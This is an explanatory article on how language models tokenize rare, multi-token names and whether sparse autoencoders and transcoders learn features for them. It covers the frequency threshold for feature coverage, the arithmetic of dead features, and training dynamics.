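# Rare and multi-token names in sparse feature dictionaries

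## Tokens, feature dictionaries and the problem of rare names

A sparse feature dictionary is a tool for reading the internal activity of a language model. The model computes with long vectors of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. The dictionary rewrites each vector as a short list of active features, many of which a person can describe in a phrase, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness, or an error in computer code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs by the computation behind them, use these dictionaries to work out which information an answer depended on. The method works much better for common concepts than for rare ones. The names of little-known people and places are hard both because they are rare and because the model usually receives them in fragments.

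Suppose the web holds only a few lines about an athlete named Anton Dravchenko, an invented example. Given the text "Anton Dravchenko competes in the sport of", a model correctly continues with "wrestling". An analyst wants to know whether the answer relied on who Dravchenko is. The training data may have contained those few lines, and the model may have recalled them. But it could also have inferred the answer, because the surname looks Ukrainian, the sentence concerns an athlete, and wrestling is a fair guess for an unfamiliar Ukrainian athlete. Since recall and inference would both produce "wrestling", the analyst has to look inside the model to tell which occurred.

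### From the name to the answer

The model does not receive words. A tokenizer, a separate program that runs first, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Suppose that "Anton" comes out whole and the surname in three pieces: "Dr", "av" and "chenko". The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out details, one layer does the following at position $t$:

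$$x^{\text{mid}}_t = x_t + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}_h(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x^{\text{next}}_t = x^{\text{mid}}_t + \mathrm{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}_t)$$

In the first step, attention, each head $h$ copies information from the current and earlier positions into position $t$. No other part of the model moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at position $t$ alone. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

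At "Dr", the model has no information about what follows, and the same token also stands for "doctor". The whole surname first becomes available at its last token, "chenko", after attention has brought in the two earlier fragments. To recall anything about the man, the model must first combine the fragments into one representation, a process researchers call detokenization. Attention must then carry whatever the model recalls to "of", where the model computes the next token.

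### Why rare names arrive in pieces

The usual way of building a vocabulary comes from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) applied byte pair encoding, a data compression algorithm, to words. Every word in the training text starts as a string of characters with an end-of-word marker. The algorithm counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, replaces the most frequent pair everywhere with one new symbol, and repeats this for a fixed number of merges. The vocabulary is the original characters plus one symbol per merge. In the paper's toy example, a text with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" yields the symbols "low" and a word-final "er", so the unseen word "lower" is split into those two pieces.

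A common name appears often enough to get every merge it needs and become a single token. "Dravchenko" is so rare that the merge that would complete it never comes near the top of the count, but "chenko" ends many surnames and can become a token of its own. Sennrich and colleagues had names in mind when they designed this method. Of 100 rare words they sampled from their German training data, 21 were names, and they argued that a translation system can often copy or transliterate a name piece by piece. Splitting a name does little harm in translation, but it does more when the task is to recall something about the bearer, because neither "av" nor "chenko" identifies one man.

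In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 language-model tokenizers to count how many were kept as a single token. A tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole, for instance, but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Only 23,095 of the names, under 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The number of names kept whole ranged from 4,998 in DeepSeek's vocabulary to 20,020 in Aya's.

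Frequency explains much, but not all, of why tokenizers keep some names whole and split others. In Nayeem and Rafiei's regression, a name one standard deviation more frequent on a logarithmic scale had 2.94 times the odds of being whole in at least one tokenizer, and a name one standard deviation longer had about half the odds. With both held constant, names associated with men still had 3.36 times the odds of names associated with women, and names associated with Black Americans had less than half the odds of names associated with white Americans. So a split name is not always rare. The number of tokens in a split name is also a poor guide to its rarity. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted 608 first names in Wikipedia and a corpus of books, and found that single-token names were more frequent on average, but that multi-token names had similar frequencies however many tokens they took.

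These counts are for first names. Even a celebrity's full name, such as "Michael Jordan", takes at least two tokens. Being rare and being split into several tokens are separate difficulties, and Dravchenko has both.

### Superposition

After following the name to "chenko", the analyst might look for a neuron, a single unit of an MLP, that responds only to Dravchenko. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this explanation in full and treats a feature as a direction in the model's vector space. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A model that uses almost perpendicular directions can therefore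 represent many more features than it has dimensions, but it will have interference, meaning that activity along one direction registers as slight activity along others.

A small example shows why the price can be bearable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a triangle:

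$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A dark red made of only one third red lands on the point $(\tfrac13, 0)$. A salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, so the point alone doesn't determine the colour. If at most two of red, green and blue may be present at once, the salmon is ruled out and each point corresponds to a single colour. Limiting the number of active features also makes them recoverable in high dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with $n$ features in $d$ dimensions and suitably spread directions, one can almost always identify the active features if there are at most on the order of $d/\log n$ of them. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination requires a stricter limit, of order $\sqrt d$.

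A name like Dravchenko's suits this scheme well. Hardly any text mentions him, so a direction for him would almost never interfere with anything. The geometry leaves room for a large model to hold directions for many obscure people, but that doesn't establish that real models do so. Elhage and colleagues worked with small networks on synthetic data, and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over.

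### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is roughly right, the vector at "chenko" is a sum of a few directions from a very long list that nobody has written down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic, and their version has become a standard one. The encoder takes the model's vector $x$ and computes an activation for each feature $i$:

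$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature whose encoder direction does not match the vector well enough stays off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active feature, each scaled by its activation:

$$\hat x = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large sample of tokens:

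$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\;\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert\;\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second penalises every activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction because the SAE could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some SAEs drop the sparsity penalty. In the TopK version, which *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes alongside the penalised one, the encoder keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

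The loss has no term for meaning, names or human readers. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number the network computes, from a concept, which is a quality a person can put into words. After training, a person or another language model links the two by reading the passages on which a feature is most active and writing a label for it. A dedicated feature for Dravchenko would be one whose main meaning, judged from those passages, is Dravchenko.

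### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, which makes it awkward for the analyst's question about "wrestling", since that question concerns a series of steps. An MLP has many neurons between the features before it and the features after it, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so a measured effect of one feature on another holds only for the input used in the measurement. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether it always does, or whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on other inputs.

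Their remedy is the transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It takes in the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction and $z(x)$ is the list of its feature activations, whose sum serves as the sparsity penalty. When transcoders replace the MLPs, one feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number. This number depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

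Ordinary transcoders work one layer at a time, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, point out a nuisance that follows. Similar features turn up in layer after layer, and a chart of the computation fills with copies of the same concept. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, lets a feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all features up to that layer:

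$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. All layers train together. The loss adds up the squared prediction error of every layer and includes a sparsity penalty that levels off as an activation grows, so that a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. CLTs have many more parameters and cost more to train, and per-layer transcoders remain in use, for instance in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

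An attribution graph uses a feature dictionary to show the steps a model took to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes are tokens, active features and reconstruction errors, and its edges are the linear effects between them. Analysts use the graph to form a hypothesis about the mechanism, then test it by changing the relevant features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

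### Knowledge, coverage and use

The analyst can ask whether the model has learned about Dravchenko, whether the dictionary has a feature for him, and whether a trace shows that his identity contributed to the answer. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ.

The analyst can test whether the model knows anything about Dravchenko without using a feature dictionary. The test is to ask the model for his birthplace, club and weight class, and then ask the same questions about made-up wrestlers with similar surnames. If the answers about Dravchenko are right more often than guessing would allow, the model has stored something about him. A single correct answer of "wrestling" is not enough to show this.

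Whether a name has a dedicated feature also depends on the dictionary's size and the text used to train it. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet they could find no feature for some boroughs even in their largest dictionary. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The reconstruction may still contain the information, because several broader features can together identify one thing. Templeton and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together would specify New York City. However, Peng and colleagues stress that a reconstruction holds less information than the vector it approximates, and information about a rarely mentioned wrestler could plausibly be lost. A dictionary might also contain a feature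 for a surname even though the model can't report anything about the people who have it.

Showing that a model uses a feature is harder than showing that the feature is present, because a feature can be active without affecting the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a text in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". One of the most active features was for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", which does little to explain why the model continued with "sad". A feature for sadness was less active but ranked near the top by its effect on the answer. Good evidence that the model uses a feature specific to Dravchenko would be a path in the attribution graph from that feature at "chenko" to "wrestling", together with an experiment in which suppressing the feature changes the answer.

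The analyst may well find no such feature. In a transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature whose strongest input tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames. A graph for the wrestling prompt might show a feature of that kind, another for sport, and paths from both to the answer. The graph would look like this if the model had guessed from the type of surname, but it could look the same if the model had recalled the man and the dictionary had no feature to represent that.

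## How a concept's frequency predicts whether it gets a feature

A concept that is rarely mentioned online, such as a little-known wrestler, probably has no feature of its own, even in a very large dictionary. The main evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who checked which items on lists of known concepts had a feature in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and compared the results with how often each concept occurs in text.

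### How the study decided that a feature exists

The researchers trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the final token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each one responds to. A person read the explanations and judged whether any named the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the feature.

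The paper uses Feynman to show where it draws the line for that judgement. An explanation that mentions mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one that mentions mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just barely count.

Each step can miss a feature that exists. The researchers looked at only the top five features, although a token could have many more active (the average was somewhere below 300), so a Feynman feature in sixth place would have counted as missing. Sonnet might also describe a feature for one small town as a feature for towns in that region, and it seems more likely to make this mistake with an obscure town than with Paris. The rule about subsets also helps common concepts, because they can have several features that might each count. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle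 one and eleven in the largest, and the judge might have accepted an explanation of any one of the eleven. An obscure place has no such set of features. These effects could explain some of the advantage of common concepts, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### The London boroughs and the frequency curve

Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues found features in the 34-million-feature dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 of the 32 had no feature that their procedure could detect. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had extracted. That is plausible, but the model might also identify some boroughs by combining broader features, without a separate direction for each.

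One study examined what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). The researchers chose concepts that a single word expresses fairly unambiguously, and aimed for a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its word, with a space on either side, in a proxy for the dictionary's training text.

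Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a feature, while those that appear rarely or not at all had none. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency a concept needed to get a feature was roughly the same in all four categories, which suggests that the kind of concept matters little.

The most useful result concerns the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature. In all three dictionaries this 50% point lay slightly below one divided by the number of alive features, meaning features that still activate on some inputs after training. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's frequencies by its number of alive features, the three curves approximately overlapped. The shared curve looked like a sigmoid, an S-shape that climbs from near zero to near one, when they plotted it against the logarithm of frequency. One way to write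 such a curve is

$$P(\text{feature}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + (f_{50}/f)^{s}}, \qquad f_{50} \text{ slightly below } \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency per token, $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of alive features, and $s$ sets how steep the climb is. Only the ratio of $f$ to $f_{50}$ matters. A concept half as common as another therefore needs a dictionary with about twice as many alive features to have the same chance.

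### The arithmetic of the threshold

Only alive features count here, and many features in large dictionaries are dead. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The last two columns below are calculated from the sizes of their dictionaries and the share of features that were dead in each.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive | One over alive, per billion tokens |
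|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 85 |

A concept needed about 80 mentions per billion tokens, or very roughly one mention per hundred novels, to have an even chance of getting a feature in the largest dictionary. This estimate comes from the dictionary's number of alive features, which the paper rounds to 12 million. One divided by 12 million is about 83 per billion, and the 50% point lay slightly below that. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest, but its threshold was only about 11 times lower because so many of the added features were dead.

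If Dravchenko's name occurs once in a billion tokens, the same rule implies that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive features to have a 50% chance of containing one for him. That is about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues add that if a concept must appear in the training text some fixed number of times for a dictionary to learn it, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If both rise 83-fold, compute rises by a factor of about 7,000, assuming the share of dead features doesn't increase.

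The billion-feature estimate is a long extrapolation. The three dictionaries span an 11-fold range of alive features, and the estimate is 83 times the largest dictionary's count. Later work has sometimes treated it as a result. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites Templeton and colleagues for the finding that dictionaries "on the order of billions of features" are necessary to capture rare concepts reliably. Templeton and colleagues did not train a dictionary that large. Their estimate was also for about one billion alive features, which would give a once-in-a-billion concept only a roughly even chance of getting a feature, too low to count as reliable capture.

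The test for dead features can also miscount working features for rare concepts. A concept with 80 mentions per billion tokens appears on average 0.8 times in a sample of ten million. If mentions are scattered at random, about 45% of such samples contain none, and a feature that responds only to that concept would look dead in those samples even if it worked perfectly. For a concept mentioned once per billion tokens, the figure is 99%. The risk is lower for real features, since many also respond to descriptions of a thing that don't use its name. It is also fairly low for the smaller dictionaries, because a concept at their thresholds would appear about four or ten times in the sample. But some of the 65% of features that counted as dead in the largest dictionary may have been working features for rare things, and a billion-feature dictionary would need to be tested on a far larger sample.

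### What the design leaves open

Searching for an exact string gives a rough measure of frequency. Templeton and colleagues note that it produces false positives for words such as "lead", which is both an element and a verb. It must also miss names followed by a comma or full stop, and most mentions in other languages, even though Sonnet's features often respond to the same concept in different languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of the several languages they tried. If the search misses about the same share of mentions for every concept, the curve shifts sideways but keeps its shape. The link between frequency and coverage is therefore better established than the figure of 80 per billion.

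The study also could not separate the effect of the model's training data from that of the dictionary's, because the two mixtures were very similar. A rare concept might lack a feature because it appeared too rarely in the model's data for the model to form a direction for it, or too rarely in the dictionary's data for the dictionary to find an existing direction. A dictionary trained on more text about wrestlers might find a direction for Dravchenko, but only if the model formed one. The boroughs suggest that the dictionary is the limit, since Sonnet had plainly learned about all of them. A direct test would train a dictionary on text in which certain names are much more common than in the model's training data, and check whether those names gain features.

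For names, the most awkward limitation is that the concepts were single words, and a rare word may still be more than one token. Sonnet's tokenizer probably split "praseodymium" into several tokens, for example, but kept "iron" whole. If so, the rarer words in each list were also split more often, and the curve mixes the effect of rarity with any effect of splitting. Separating the two would require comparing whole and split words of equal frequency. Such pairs should be easy to find among first names, because Nayeem and Rafiei found by regression that frequency only partly determines which names a tokenizer keeps whole.

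It isn't clear which frequency to use for a full name. A count of the string "Anton Dravchenko" misses passages that use only the surname, but a count of the surname includes his relatives and anyone else who shares it. The feature would have to activate on the fragment "chenko", which is far more common than the full name or the surname. The rule might hold if we counted passages about the man instead, but the study isn't enough to confirm this, because its words were chosen to have few other common meanings.

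We don't know whether a name of several words needs more mentions than a single word to get a feature, and other parts of the paper help only a little. Most London boroughs have one-word names, so 60% coverage could include all of the few longer names, such as Tower Hamlets, or none of them. Templeton and colleagues also show features for Margaret Thatcher, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin, so a name of several words can get a feature if its bearer is famous enough.

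### The nearest later studies

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the frequency curve, whether with multi-token names, with transcoders or on an open model. Some later work is similar enough to be informative.

In the closest work on transcoders, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) used a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They took 82 entities from four kinds of factual question, such as the capital of the state that contains a given city, and grouped the features in each attribution graph by the concept they seemed to represent. They then suppressed one entity's features, amplified another's, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. It did for 72.8% of US state pairs, 77.8% of book character pairs, 41.7% of product pairs and 18.9% of painting pairs.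 With random features, matched for number and layer, the rate was between 0% and 7.6%.

These results show that a transcoder can have usable features for many named things, but not how coverage depends on frequency, because Birardi and Paulo didn't compare success with how often each entity occurs in text. Their test also counted a swap as successful if the new text contained the first token of the target answer, so the model did not have to complete a multi-token name. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the model already gave those states' capitals a low probability. Rarity could be part of the reason, but then it would affect the model's knowledge as well as the dictionary.

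*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also used state capitals, with 100 prompts. In its graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, a group of transcoder features represented Vermont, the intermediate step to Montpelier. A graph of ordinary MLP neurons for the same prompt had no such group. But US states are common concepts, so the result is little evidence of whether a wrestler mentioned on only a handful of web pages would get a feature.

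It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to a cross-layer transcoder. The one for Gemma-2-2B has about 2.5 million features spread over 26 layers, or roughly 96,000 per layer. If every feature were alive and counted towards the total, the 50% point would be near 400 mentions per billion tokens. If only the features that read at one layer counted, it would be above 10,000. A replication would have to determine which estimate is closer, or whether the rule holds for transcoders at all.

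Experiments on open models provide better evidence that whether a concept gets a feature depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same text and differed only in their random starting weights. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A borough missing from one dictionary might therefore appear in another trained the same way from different starting weights.

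Rarer features seem to depend more on this luck. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained SAEs more than once on synthetic data whose true features they knew, with a long tail of rare ones. The rarer a feature was, the less alike its learned versions were, and the SAEs learned the rarest features inconsistently or not at all. This agrees with the curve from Sonnet, whose true features are unknown.

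Frequency is only part of the explanation. In the Pythia experiment, many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were active *more* often than the features common to all nine. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to predict from one training run which features would reappear in others. The score is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen feature that reappears above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610, while six statistics together scored 0.869.

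These stability results don't necessarily contradict the frequency account, because they measure something different. The stability studies start from features that a dictionary has learned, whereas Templeton and colleagues started from concepts, including those that never got a feature. If ten training runs all fail to learn a feature for Dravchenko, he is left out of any comparison of stability between those runs. Frequency could therefore strongly affect whether a concept gets any feature but have much less effect on whether a given feature reappears in another run.

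*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models. That dictionary has two separate features for the word "United", which is one reason not to count 12 million alive features as 12 million concepts. *SharedSAE* also cautions that the usual measures of a dictionary's quality average over all tokens, so rare tokens get little weight. A dictionary could lose every name below the threshold and its average reconstruction would hardly change.

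### A rare attribute in bird photographs

Researchers can avoid one difficulty by studying image models, because some collections of photographs come with human labels for everything they want to look for. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a collection of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or underpart colour. They trained SAEs of 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they searched for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity across the photographs best matched the labels.

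Klotz and colleagues found no feature for one attribute, purple underparts, in the dictionary they examined. Of the four photographs that most strongly activated the best-matching group, none showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute this to rarity because very few photographs in the dataset show such a bird. They may well be right, but this is a single example and there are other possible explanations. The dictionary had 256 features, fewer than the number of attributes. It also failed on orange upperparts, for a different reason, because its features had picked up the colour orange but not where on the bird it was.

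The study's more important lesson for a replication is about false matches. Klotz and colleagues also scored an *untrained* SAE, whose weights were still random. Its matching scores rose steadily as they increased its size from 128 to 4,096 features, for both image models and for a second collection of photographs. With more features to choose from, the search is more likely to find one that fits the labels by accident. They therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one:

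$$\Delta\text{Match} = \text{Match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports that random SAEs consistently had higher coverage than trained ones. Coverage in that paper is a geometric score that rises when a dictionary's directions are more spread out. Training gathers the directions around meaningful concepts, so they end up closer together than random ones.

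Accidental matches probably don't explain much of the higher coverage that Templeton and colleagues found in larger dictionaries. They checked five features per concept in every dictionary, so larger ones gave them no more candidates to choose from. An accidental match would also have needed an explanation that named the right element or city. Anyone repeating the study with names could still easily add an untrained dictionary as a control, which would be especially useful if they search the whole dictionary for the best match.

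Klotz and colleagues used a second check that could also be applied to names. They edited bird photographs to change a single attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For TopK SAEs, a common type, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 features, but responded less and less reliably to the edits. The equivalent for names would be to replace Dravchenko with another wrestler who has a similar surname and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A feature that stays on after the swap is not specific to Dravchenko and may instead represent Ukrainian surnames or wrestlers.

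## Why training favours frequent concepts

A dictionary's training loss is an average over tokens, so leaving out a rare concept barely raises the loss. Each occurrence of a concept also gives training a chance to improve the feature that represents it. A rare concept may therefore lack a good feature because the available features went to common concepts, or because training ended before its own feature had formed.

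### Dividing a limited number of features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ features among the concepts in a model's activity. (They call the concepts "features" and the dictionary's features "latents".) They adapt a calculation that Brill made in 2024 for neural networks in general. To keep it simple, they assume that each feature is active for only one concept and that different concepts use perpendicular directions. The error on one concept then doesn't affect the error on another, and the average loss is a sum:

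$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which concept $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of features for that concept, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss the concept causes on those tokens.

In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present as a vector of length 1. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, it misses the whole vector and the loss is 1. With one feature, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. More features for the same concept don't reduce the loss further. The first feature for concept $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every concept, the total loss is lowest when the dictionary's $N$ features represent the $N$ most frequent concepts, one each. Dravchenko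 would get a feature only after every more common concept had one.

This calculation gives a sharp cutoff after the $N$th concept, whereas coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet rose gradually with frequency. Song and colleagues also found a gradual pattern in synthetic data. They made 800 true features in ten equal groups, with the tenth group appearing a tenth as often as the first, and trained a dictionary of 80 features. The first group alone had 80 true features, so the calculation would give it the whole dictionary. Instead, the number of learned features per group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the first group had about 38 of the 80 features and the tenth had one or two. Overlap between the true directions could explain the difference, since one learned feature can then partly reconstruct several of them.

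The simple case also treats all concepts as equally strong. Suppose that recalling Dravchenko adds a vector of length $m$ at "chenko". A feature with activation $a$ leaves a loss of $(m-a)^2 + \lambda a$, and at the best value of $a$ it saves $(m-\lambda/2)^2$ per mention. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the saving at $m = 0.3$ is about a fourteenth of the saving at $m = 1$. If $m$ is below 0.05, a feature for him doesn't lower the loss at all, however often his name occurs. The vector for an obscure man could well be short, which would further reduce the saving from a feature for him.

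### Common concepts that use thousands of features

Some concepts have a range of values, so a single direction can't represent them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in GPT-2, the features for weekday names form a cycle. Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold, and worry that a common manifold might keep using up features that could have represented rare concepts.

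Extra features can lower an SAE's loss even when its reconstruction is already exact. For example, four features pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point on a unit circle. A point halfway between right and up needs two features with activations of about 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A fifth feature pointing straight at it would need an activation of only 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on synthetic points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of features, then levelled off.

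Now compare one more feature for such a manifold with a first feature for a rare concept. Assume that the manifold is present on 1% of tokens, that its loss falls as $n^{-0.5}$, and that it already has 1,000 features. The next one lowers the average loss by about

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 1000^{-1.5} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

A rare concept that occurs once in ten million tokens, with a saving of 0.9 per occurrence, would lower it by

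$$10^{-7} \times 0.9 = 9 \times 10^{-8}$$

The manifold's 1,001st feature is worth almost twice as much as the rare concept's first. The rare concept's first feature becomes the more valuable addition only when the manifold has about 1,460 features. For a man mentioned once in a billion tokens, the threshold is about 31,000 features.

Whether this becomes a serious problem depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$th most common concept fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on each concept fall as $n^{-\beta}$ as it gets more features. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

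$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, a dictionary ten times larger would cover only five times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues also ran a numerical simulation in which only the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed just one feature. The best division of 100 million features gave about 97 million to the manifold and 3 million to other concepts, one each. They calculated this division without a trained SAE or language model.

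Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries behave this way, and their experiments gave mixed results. On synthetic hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell very slowly as features were added, with $\beta$ around 0.05, and was still falling at 10,000 features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, probably because a feature tuned to a narrow range of directions at one distance would respond to a much wider range further out. Real concepts do seem to vary in intensity, which Michaud and colleagues consider the strongest argument against the worry.

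Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of crowding in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. If thousands of features lay on one small manifold, their directions would be nearly identical. Few features had a neighbour that close, and in the one dictionary where the researchers examined the exceptions, the neighbours were all dead. An SAE for an image model had many more nearly identical features, but these could be plain duplicates.

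The frequency threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle the question either. Under the model's assumptions, the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the favourable case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the unfavourable one. The measured threshold falls roughly as $1/N$, which is compatible with a small $\alpha$ or a small $\beta$.

### Rare features learn slowly

So far the argument has concerned the best possible dictionary. Training may stop well before it reaches that dictionary, and it improves rare features more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, work out how much more slowly. Training adjusts a feature's decoder direction by following the gradient, the change that would lower the loss fastest. A token on which the feature is inactive contributes nothing to this gradient. For an isolated feature that is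 active with probability $\rho$, the average gradient is

$$\rho\,(\phi - \phi^*)$$

where $\phi$ is the feature's current direction and $\phi^*$ is the best one. With learning rate $\eta$, the error therefore shrinks as

$$\phi(t) - \phi^* = e^{-\eta \rho t}\,\bigl(\phi(0) - \phi^*\bigr)$$

A feature that is active half as often takes twice as long to remove the same share of its error.

Many SAEs are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This boosts small gradients but doesn't fully compensate for rarity. In a simplified analysis, Vafaii and colleagues show that if one feature is 10,000 times as common as another, the slowest part of learning still takes at least 100 times (the square root of 10,000) as long as the fastest. The analysis assumes that the active features on each token are already known. In practice, the encoder must also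 learn to detect a rare feature from the same few examples.

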